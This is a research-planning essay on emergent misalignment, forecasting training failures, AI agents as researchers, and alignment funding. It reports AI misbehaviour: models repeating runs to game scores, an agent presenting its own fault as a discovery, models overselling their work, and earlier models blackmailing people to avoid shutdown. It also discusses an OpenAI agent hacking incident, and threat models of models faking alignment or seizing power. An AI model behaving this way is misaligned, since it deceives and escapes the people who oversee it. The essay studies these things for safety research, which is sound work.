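This is the nearest thing to an empirical law of emergent misalignment. It holds across several model families and uses distances measured before the harmful training. The relationship is weaker than −0.73 suggests because Li and colleagues correlated averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out much of the noise, and reported the result from the network layer that worked best. It also fails when a few random characters or word fragments are added to the end of a question. These additions barely change the question's meaning, but the average evilness score varied by more than 50 points depending on which were added, and distance predicted almost none of that variation. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the trained models' scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75,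 but they could fit it only after training a model and scoring its answers.

They also use the distance pattern as evidence against the persona account. When they told ordinary models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, so the instruction did not reproduce the pattern that training produces. But the four models varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69. The result counts against a simple switch to an evil character, but it is still possible that the models have a persona that some questions bring out more than others.

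### Rival causes

Researchers still dispute the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the proposed explanations into three groups. Some researchers think training strengthens a misaligned persona the model already contained. Others think the model picks up the intention or context implied by the data, such as a programmer who means harm. A third group attributes the misbehaviour to the training process itself. Soligo and colleagues (2026), for example, argue that a network learns to misbehave broadly more easily than on one task alone. These explanations make competing predictions, but nobody has yet been able to test them against one another because their supporters used different models, data and training methods.

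Measurement problems make misbehaviour harder to forecast. Many studies count misaligned answers with the method of the first paper, which used eight questions, but the resulting rate depends on the questions, the AI judge and the cutoff for a bad answer. The method can also count a model as malicious when it has only become less capable. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items on eight behaviours, including deception and sycophancy. They left out items from the subject a model was trained on, and trained a comparison model on the same questions with harmless answers. Some models with nearly the same rate on the old test misbehaved in quite different ways, so a theory that predicted that rate correctly might still be wrong about what the models do.

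Emergent misalignment can also result from reward hacking. In 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues produced it by training models to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks, and that November Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported it in the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for their products. These findings matter more in practice than the insecure-code result, because many developers reinforce reward hacking by mistake, while few would deliberately train a chatbot on harmful examples.

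Wang and colleagues make the reasonable conjecture that a model which learns shortcuts also learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and carries this habit elsewhere. They place this within a general "Proxy Compression Hypothesis", in which the evaluator's score is *e* = *C*(*z*), where *z* stands for everything people value in an answer and *C* compresses it into one number. A valid proof and an invented one may therefore get the same score. The formula restates the difference between a proxy reward and the true one, and nobody could use it to calculate which shortcuts will spread.

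### Forecasting failures from training data

A developer about to train a model may care less about what causes misbehaviour than about whether a particular dataset is safe. In February, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) set out the task of predicting unintended behaviour before training. In September, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 training sets and 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy, reward hacking, deception and power-seeking. Each question asks for the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will make one kind of failure clearly more common.

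To find the answers, they trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, each with four options, one of them misaligned. In one sycophancy question, a user calls putting an entire life's savings into high-risk investments a bold and smart move, and the misaligned option praises the user's instinct. A failure counted as emerging only if the model chose misaligned options more often after training, and the increase was both statistically significant and larger than harmless training would cause.

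Ten of the training sets each contained one type of failure in one subject, such as sycophantic business advice, that was subtle enough to get past an AI safety monitor. Six contained only accurate answers to factual questions. The other 16 came from two collections of ordinary training data, and most of them had bad examples mixed in.

The best method combined four pieces of information in a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several scores into a probability:

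- how often the failure had emerged in earlier training runs
- how consistently the data pushes a model toward that failure, as judged by AI systems that read it
- the highest such score the data received for any of the 16 failures
- how often the model already chose the misaligned option

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, with training sets that were not used in the fitting. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that the method assigns a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

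| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model forecasts its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Best of 17 leading models asked directly (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| An open model trained on earlier cases | 0.682 |
| How common the failure is, with no other information | 0.713 |
| Leading models shown the results of weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the same four pieces of information | 0.785 |
| The fitted formula | 0.801 |

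The formula is clearly better than guessing, but much of its success comes from knowing which failures are common. Predictions based on that information alone are better than those of every leading model asked directly, although they are useless for deciding which of two training sets is more likely to cause a given failure. That requires reading the data, which raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79 when Chen and colleagues compared cases within one failure.

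Reading the data didn't help predict which failures a dataset would cause. Dropping the score for the specific failure made no difference as long as the highest score for any failure was kept. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly estimates how hazardous a training set is, with only a weak correction for the model. This fits the main fact about emergent misalignment, that data with one flaw tends to cause many failures at once.

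The probabilities themselves are only moderately informative. The formula's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if not), was 0.134. Lower is better, and since the failure emerged in 22 percent of the test cases, forecasting 22 percent every time would have scored 0.173. The 426 test cases came from only nine training sets, six of them versions of the same collection. With other random divisions of the models and data, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

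This is a rough statistical regularity, less exact than Gao's curves for reward models, and it doesn't explain why any failure emerges. It could still be useful if developers could use it to clean their data. Chen and colleagues tried this by removing the 244 conversations their method flagged from a set of 1,000 ordinary ones. Models trained on the rest chose slightly fewer misaligned options than models trained on all 1,000. But for GPT-4.1, deleting 244 conversations at random worked better. When an AI auditor held long conversations with versions of that model, the filtering made no clear difference.

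The forecasts cover only training on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning, which is probably the source of coding agents' reward hacking. Someone must also name a failure before the method can forecast it, and in early 2025 nobody would have thought to ask whether training on insecure code would make a chatbot recommend violence. Chen and colleagues propose the harder test of fitting the formula without some failures and checking whether it still flags the data that causes them.

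## Evidence on whether AI researchers will shorten the wait

People did all the research in the historical cases, from Joseph Fraunhofer's map of dark lines in the sun's spectrum to the first crystal structures. AI systems may do much of the research on sycophancy and reward hacking, which is the best reason to doubt that alignment will have to wait as long for a theory. In 2026 these systems became very good at solving problems with checkable answers. There is much less evidence that they can find the concepts an explanatory theory needs.

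### Two conjectures settled in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture 80 years later, in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* If the 117-year half-life of older conjectures had still applied, the conjecture would have had about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved in any given year.

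In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It implies that for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* reports that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean certified it, and human experts have gone through it and understood it, as Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

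Reliable checking makes this kind of search far more productive. Suppose a system has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem on each attempt and makes 5,000 attempts. It should succeed about five times, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent. A proof checker will pick out the successes.

Suppose an AI system writes 5,000 theories of sycophancy, and five of them are right. If judges accept every right theory and 5 percent of the wrong ones, they will accept about 255, of which only 2 percent are right. Generating more theories of the same quality would lengthen the list without raising that percentage. The judges could easily do worse, since anyone who judged theories of the atom in 1913 by how closely they fit the data would have preferred John Nicholson's to Niels Bohr's.

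Mathematicians had also stated exactly what someone had to prove or disprove, which nobody has done for sycophancy.

### Choosing the next experiment

Research on neural networks relies more on experiments than on proofs. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments for a fixed research problem. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. This separated judgement from programming skill. The eight unpublished tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts, and each run could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip.

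Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and took the best attempt as the standard. They then calculated

multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed,

where both times are for reaching the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing time they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up.

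More efficient experiments shorten only the part of a wait spent on experiments. If a ten-year wait were split evenly between running experiments and finding the right idea, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient would reduce the wait to 5/2.3 + 5 = 7.2 years, and no further gain in efficiency could bring it below five years.

To see how original the models' work was, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 final submissions. Most used a known recipe or combined known parts, some changed a known part, and none contained a part that was new to the literature. But none of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required invention. Combining known ideas can also end a long wait, as it did in Max Laue's experiment on crystals.

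Jaffe and Sherburn also repeated four tasks without letting the model see how its work would be scored, and the results are more worrying for theory-building. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. But a large drop is to be expected, because a researcher without a score has to work out what counts as progress, as someone trying to explain sycophancy must.

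Models also seem to be worse at judging which projects are worth starting. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Another AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged the results. They found 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models' top-ranked experiments were better than random picks, but not demonstrably better than the ones they had written down first.

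Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5's judgement on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model chose the same proposal as experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the experienced researchers' choices 77 percent of the time. Even 77 percent is low, which suggests that experts have only a rough idea of which safety research is worth doing.

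### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked authors from the original teams to review what the agent wrote. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how language models' personas are structured and how controllable they are. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for experiments.

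The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their computing set-up. Their initial hypotheses resembled the original authors' first ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

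The habit of dropping an idea after one failed test would be especially harmful in a search for a theory. An agent with this habit would have given up on the regularity of crystals when Woldemar Voigt's measurements seemed to refute it.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers also had their own views on how to answer the questions. Opus 4.8 is no longer among the best models either. Its multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84, against 2.3 for Opus 5.5. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures occurred.

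A test by the research group Epoch AI did have a score, but required the agents to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new training method. The test compared their methods with a recent human one in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. The human method was published too late for either model to have seen it. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier work, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

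Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described these runs as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This was probably reward hacking, and such behavior is a serious obstacle to using these models to study reward hacking, because people would have to check every result.

Models can also mistake a fault in an experiment for a discovery. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of its test runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met Epoch's standard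 for its employees. In research tasks they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

Using more agents has not clearly solved the problem. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. The agents were good at catching mistakes. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But they had few new ideas, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

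Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Agents running on the newest models did far better than the others, but none produced a fundamentally new method. People have found deeper improvements in a similar contest. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a training method that came from original mathematical work and cut training time by 21 percent.

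Some of these weaknesses may have simple remedies. Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that research agents tend to keep trying variations on one idea. He periodically split an agent into several copies that kept its files but not its conversation history, and continued with the copy that scored highest. Over 13 tasks, this raised the average score by 66 percent compared with a single long run using the same computing. The method still needs a score to choose between the copies.

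### Why concepts are harder to check

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that how far people can automate alignment research depends on how well they can evaluate it. He distinguishes three kinds of research. In "number go up" research, a single measure shows whether something has improved. In normal science, researchers have to interpret their results, but they can test an interpretation by using it to predict the outcome of another experiment. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or much of the theory of agency, people can judge an answer only by thinking and arguing about it, and they often still disagree.

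*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* is good evidence for optimism about the first kind. In this study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods that would reduce ten failures in a model, including deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, and they beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents starting ideas from humans did not help.

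So AI may reduce sycophancy well before anyone explains it, which would meet much of the engineering need. But the study takes the benchmarks as given. An agent can lower a sycophancy score without finding out whether false agreement and flattery share a cause, or whether the test really measures sycophancy.

An explanatory theory of sycophancy falls somewhere between Carlsmith's second and third kinds. Researchers can test a proposed theory's predictions on real models, but deciding what the theory should be about (raters' preferences, a persona, or several separate behaviours) is conceptual. A theory based on a poor choice can still pass many tests. For example, Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the correct gas law from the false assumption that heat is a fluid.

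Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will first automate the empirical work and then use it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For example, they could run many experiments on whether debates between AIs help human judges reach correct conclusions. He acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy, where nobody has an answer key. There, people would have to trust methods that had worked on questions with known answers. The plan is reasonable, and thermometer makers improved their standards in similar rounds, but the process took them decades.

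Commercial incentives may also favour prediction over explanation. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that AI for physics has developed in the reverse order to physics. People first learned to predict eclipses from repeating patterns, then found laws such as Kepler's, and later derived those laws from deeper principles. Early AI systems such as BACON searched data for explicit formulas, while the best-known recent ones, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, make excellent predictions without giving a formula. The paper's table of discoveries has a question mark where an AI-made mathematical framework would go.

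They attribute this to what people choose to build rather than to a limit on AI. The trend is not universal, since the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is an explicit argument that experts could follow. But the same incentive could arise in alignment. A developer would gladly pay for a network that reliably predicted which training data would make a chatbot sycophantic, even though researchers would then have another network to explain.

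### Benchmarks of theory-building

The benchmarks that come closest to testing theory-building use invented worlds. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from ARIA, a British government research funding agency, gives a team of agents three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to investigate a virtual world with hidden rules. The team then submits its best theory. ARIA cautions that this tests how agents search under controlled conditions, not how they would do in a real laboratory. The designers know the hidden rules, so they can mark the theory. They have also decided what the instruments measure, whereas chemists and physicists studying heat took generations to work out what theirs measured.

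The other tests fix different parts of the research in advance:

| Test | What the agent was given | What the agent had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of conjectures | An exact statement | A proof or disproof |
| TasteVal | A problem and a score | Experiments |
| Epoch's training-method test | A goal and a score | A new method |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Hypotheses, methods and a standard of success |

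The agents did worst in the last two. The comparison is rough because the tests used different models and human standards, but it fits the drop that Jaffe and Sherburn measured when they hid the scoring. High scores on TasteVal are therefore good evidence that AI will speed up the testing of a theory, but weak evidence that it will produce one.

None of these tests requires an agent to notice that existing concepts are wrong. Researchers could test for this by adapting the method of Kirgis and colleagues. They would choose an unpublished paper that explains a known puzzle, give an agent only the puzzle, and check whether its explanation predicts results that the human authors have withheld. The judgement would then depend less on reviewers' taste. However, few papers would be suitable, and success with a puzzle about training might not carry over to one about misbehaviour.

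### Findings that expire before anyone explains them

AI systems that speed up research will also speed up the development of new models, and a finding about one model may not hold for the next. For example, by the time Epoch's researchers had written up their experiment, developers had released models whose training data probably included the human method. The researchers could no longer test whether those models would have discovered the method themselves.

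If developers replace their models every four months and explaining a phenomenon takes three years, the phenomenon has to survive nine replacements. If it has a 95 percent chance of surviving each one in recognisable form, its chance of surviving all nine is 0.95⁹, or 63 percent. At 80 percent each time, the chance falls to 13 percent. If AI makes both explanation and replacement three times as fast, the explanation arrives after one year, but the phenomenon still has to survive nine replacements. AI therefore improves these odds only if it speeds up explanation more than it speeds up the development of new models.

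No one seems to have systematically counted which alignment findings last. The phenomena studied longest suggest that findings about broad effects last longer than measured rates or details about mechanisms.

| Finding | First report | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models shift toward a user's stated view | 2022 | Still present in 2026, at rates that vary widely |
| True reward rises and then falls as a model optimizes a proxy | 2022 | The same form of curve fitted other training methods in 2024, with new constants |
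| Narrow harmful training causes broad misbehaviour | 2025 | Found in several model families by 2026 |
| Different harmful datasets produce similar internal directions | 2025 | Failed for insecure code and medical advice in one model in 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 hacks 73 percent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it passes | 2026 | 11 percent for Fable 5.1 |

These cases may make the broad effects look more reliable than they are, because researchers are more likely to keep studying an effect that they keep finding. Four years is also short compared with the waits in older sciences. The fixes that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one they were developed on, but those models were not from later generations.

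Researchers can still study a phenomenon after it disappears from new models by keeping copies of older models with public weights. An explanation of it would then matter mainly if it also applied to newer models. For example, a theory of why Fable 5 hacked its tests would be more useful if it could also predict whether Fable 5.1 had stopped hacking or had learned to do it in ways that testers miss.

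## Planning research when the wait is of unknown length

Funders of alignment research must decide what to pay for this year without knowing whether a theory of sycophancy or reward hacking is three years or a century away. They must also choose which kinds of work to fund, because in the older sciences, work that would have shortened one wait for a theory would have made no difference to another.

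### Six kinds of work

| Kind of work | Bottleneck it relieves | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Better catalogues | Observations are too few or mix different things together | Botanists who compared whole plants |
| Instruments | Researchers cannot observe what matters | Crystals before X-rays |
| Theory | The facts are available, but nobody has combined them | The atom between 1911 and 1913 |
| Ideas from other fields | The missing piece lies outside the field | Spectral lines before the nucleus |
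| Searches for overlooked results | A correct theory is in print, but nobody uses it | Heredity from 1866 to 1900 |
| Safety practice that works without a theory | People need results before a theory arrives | Chemical analysis by unexplained lines |

Checking the existing entries in a catalogue of chatbot misbehaviour may be more useful than adding new ones. For example, researchers could find out whether false agreement and excessive praise have the same cause.

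In alignment, the main instruments are interpretability methods, which researchers use to look inside a network. They also build "model organisms", models they have deliberately given a fault. Since they know the fault is there, they can check whether a method detects it, much as a chemist tests an instrument on a sample of known composition.

Funders find it hard to seek out a missing idea from another field, because nobody knows beforehand which field has it. They can instead make many small grants to people with different training. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), works this way. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli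 at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict which of many possible networks training will produce.

Searching for overlooked results probably takes the fewest resources of the six, since AI systems can read the whole literature. Telling the good theories from the bad takes more work. A pilot could start with a well-defined puzzle, such as why the true reward falls when a model optimizes a proxy too strongly. Researchers would collect every published explanation and test its predictions on models with public weights.

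Safety practice reduces the harm done during the wait for theory, but doesn't shorten the wait. One example is AI control, which is meant to keep a model from doing damage even if the model is trying to.

### A model with a deadline

The value of extra work on theory depends on how long the wait would otherwise be. The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a theory must arrive within *T* years to be useful, and that the chance of finding one follows the same kind of exponential curve as the mathematical conjectures, with a half-life of *h* years. The chance that nobody finds it in time is

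*q* = 2^(−*T*/*h*).

Doubling the rate of theoretical progress halves the half-life, so the chance of failure falls from *q* to *q*². The chance of success therefore rises by *q* − *q*².

The table gives the chance of success for deadlines of ten years and three years. The shorter deadline is plausible. Geoffrey Irving, cofounder of the research organisation Resolution, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*.

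| Half-life | 10 years, normal rate | 10 years, doubled rate | 3 years, normal rate | 3 years, doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 years | 6% | 11% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 50% | 75% | 19% | 34% |
| 1 year | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 87.5% | 98% |

The gain is largest when *q* is ½, which happens when the half-life equals the deadline. If the half-life is much longer, doubling the rate nearly doubles the chance, but the chance remains small. If the half-life is much shorter, the theory will almost certainly arrive in time anyway.

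Nobody knows the half-life for reward hacking, but the years that have already passed are some evidence. Suppose that in 2016, when researchers listed reward hacking as a problem, a planner thought the three half-lives in the table equally likely. The chance of going ten years without a theory is 94 percent with the longest half-life, 50 percent with the middle one and 0.1 percent with the shortest. By Bayes' rule, the planner should now give the three half-lives probabilities of about 65, 35 and less than 0.1 percent, in the same order. The chance of a theory in the next ten years is then 21 percent, and doubling the rate would raise it to 33 percent. Nearly 9 of the 12 added percentage points come from the middle half-life. So a planner who thinks the wait will probably be very long can still have a good reason to pay for theory.

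### What the model leaves out

Doubling the money for theory may not double the rate of progress. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If twice the money produced only 40 percent more progress, the chance in the middle case would rise from 50 to 62 percent instead of 75.

The rate may also be far from steady. If a theory of sycophancy needs an idea that another field has not yet had, extra work by alignment researchers will achieve little until that idea appears. Developers also need time to use the theory. If uptake takes three years, the theory must arrive within seven years to meet a ten-year deadline, and the 50 percent chance falls to 38 percent. On the other hand, the model does not include the value of a partial theory, which developers may find useful.

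A more serious omission is that research can bring the deadline closer. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful. For example, they developed RLHF for language models. It was later used to help build ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into AI. In the middle case, if doubling the work on theory brought the deadline forward from ten years to eight, the chance of a timely theory would be 67 percent instead of 75. The extra work would make a timely theory less likely only if it brought the deadline below five years. But any earlier deadline would also leave less time for everyone working on other kinds of safety.

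Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, studied a similar trade-off in biology, where faster research improves health but may bring engineered pandemics sooner. Whether faster science was worth the risk depended heavily on whose forecasts Clancy used. Experts' estimates of the risk of extinction were 140 times as high as those of superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record on short-term questions. Estimates of AI risk also vary widely, so a calculation for alignment would probably be no more conclusive.

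### Whether a theory must work the first time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks people cannot safely build AI much smarter than themselves without a science of how such minds work. He bases this view on three premises in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023).

The first is that most research that helps people direct an AI also makes it more capable, and the gains in capability come sooner. Soares expects the inside of a network to be a tangle of coincidences and makeshift solutions. Anyone who untangled it far enough to see what the network was aiming at would find many inefficiencies to fix on the way. A commenter replied that the Wright brothers mostly worked on making gliders fly better, and solved steering once they had a glider good enough to steer. The commenter accepts that the two kinds of progress go together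 but disagrees with Soares about whether that is bad. The comparison is weak on this point because a crashed glider endangered only the people near it.

The second premise is that regulators can't tell real solutions from fake ones until the science is mature. Soares would trust the experts more if several teams could hand-write small programs that do what trained networks do, and could predict strange failures before anyone saw them. But in the meantime, regulators could set a lower standard by asking developers to forecast a model's failures before training it and then scoring the forecasts, as Chen and Lee's team did in *Alignment Forecasting*. Such scores are still modest, but they are harder to fake than a general assurance.

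The third premise matters most for planning. At some point an AI will be able to seize power if it wants to, and no test can fully reproduce that situation. Soares compares this to making Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. Bob knows the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour proves little. A theory could connect the test with the real case, but it would have to be right the first time. Newton's mechanics passed many tests but would still fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

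Defenders of trial and error answer that no single new model is likely to gain so large an advantage at once. Developers can make many mistakes, learn from each, and use one generation of models to help check the next. An incident mentioned by Coefficient Giving, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days, gives this some support, because outsiders could investigate the failure afterwards even though it was serious. But the answer works only while failures are visible and recoverable, and Soares's argument is about the first failure that doesn't meet those conditions.

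Even if the third premise is true, it does not show that money should go to theory. New theories often fail in new conditions, which is a reason to want a margin of safety as well. Soares suggests choosing the least ambitious task that would be enough, just as Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite in orbit. He mainly recommends that people stop building more powerful AI and look for another route, with a science of AI as the fallback.

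### Whether the field is choosing easy problems

John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, accepts that alignment needs hard theoretical work and argues that the field drives out the people who attempt it. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

The main premise is that the field keeps researchers whose problems yield visible results, whether or not those results will matter. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy. Bob studies debates between AI systems and soon has some small results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him, though nobody can easily measure whether his results will matter. Wentworth adds that newcomers tend to flinch from the hard part of a problem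 when they see no way to begin, and then find a reason to work on something easier. The proposed remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, and to give them a community of their own.

This kind of selection surely happens, but it would happen just as much in a field where the easy problems were the right ones. Wentworth acknowledges this and assumes that most alignment researchers have chosen their problems badly. One reviewer replied that much of what the essay criticises is people sensibly working on problems they can solve.

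History mostly supports the reviewer. Mendel left out traits that differed only by "more or less", and Niels Bohr explained hydrogen, the simplest atom. Both worked on easy cases, which were useful because they shared a cause with many harder ones. Nobody could have been sure of that beforehand. A funder can therefore ask Bob to predict something about a harder case and then check the prediction. This would not help Alice, who may need years without results. A few long grants might help her, although the funder could not tell slow progress from none.

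### How far trial and error can go

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that progress in alignment will probably come from experiments and rough intuition rather than theory, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come that way.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives more direct evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Anthropic uses one AI system to try to provoke a model into misbehaving and a second to judge the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was better aligned than Sonnet 4.5 from September, which was much better than the models from May of that year. Earlier models would often blackmail people to avoid being shut down. The company reduced the rate to almost zero by adding training data and rewards aimed at this kind of behaviour, without needing a theory of why models resort to blackmail.

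Later events support both sides. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, hacked its coding tasks far more often than Opus 4.7 had, so the earlier fixes had not prevented a new problem. Fable 5.1 hacked them much less often, so the developers could reduce that problem too. Trial and error seems to work well on faults that people can see, but only after they have appeared.

Leike concedes that developers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models do. This point is central to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) by Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic. Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but considers this weak evidence about future ones because researchers have not yet encountered the two hardest problems.

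One problem is supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors. People can correct a model and try again when they can check its answers, but if the work is too complicated for them to judge, they lose the feedback that trial and error depends on.

The other comes from training models on tasks that take a long time, such as running a business. These tasks reward a model for gathering money and influence. A model that developed lasting goals of its own would also have a reason to behave well during training, to keep the developers from changing those goals. Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25 percent in early 2024, and still considers it the most worrying possibility. Hubinger's estimate for another danger, that a model becomes misaligned just from learning to predict text, has fallen from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent.

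People dispute both halves of Hubinger's view. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, denies that current models are well aligned. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. If he is right, the hard part has already begun, because people find those tasks hardest to check. Optimists, by contrast, argue that models start out with human concepts of good behaviour, and that training on long tasks may not be strong enough to override them, especially if developers also look inside the models.

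Leike and Hubinger both hope to hand much of the remaining research to AI systems. Leike wants a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, which is an easier goal than aligning a superintelligence directly. Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people must still work on the hard problems, partly because they have to align the AI that does the research first and partly because they need to know what to ask of it. A commenter on Leike's essay pointed out that copies of one model may all miss the same errors. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, all three will miss a given error only once in 1,000 times if they are independent, but may do so as often as 1 time in 10 if they are copies of one model.

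The main disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can practise on the hard problems before they arrive. Hubinger thinks model organisms make this possible, and wants researchers to build ones that have become misaligned through training on long tasks. This would be worth doing under most of these views. The case for trial and error would be stronger if the misalignment proved easy to find and remove, and if it proved hard, researchers would learn that while the model was still confined to a laboratory.

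### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The estimates for nine funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, so if it misjudged the bottleneck, most of the money would be affected.

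The table gives the main purpose of four of its recent grants.

| Recipient | Amount | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Theory, combined with experiments |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Safety practice, including AI control |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Measuring the progress of AI |
| An institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million | Bringing in ideas from mathematics |

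Theory gets about half of this money, but Coefficient Giving chose which grants to highlight, so they may not be typical. None of the four grants is mainly for checking what tests of misbehaviour actually measure or for searching the existing literature.

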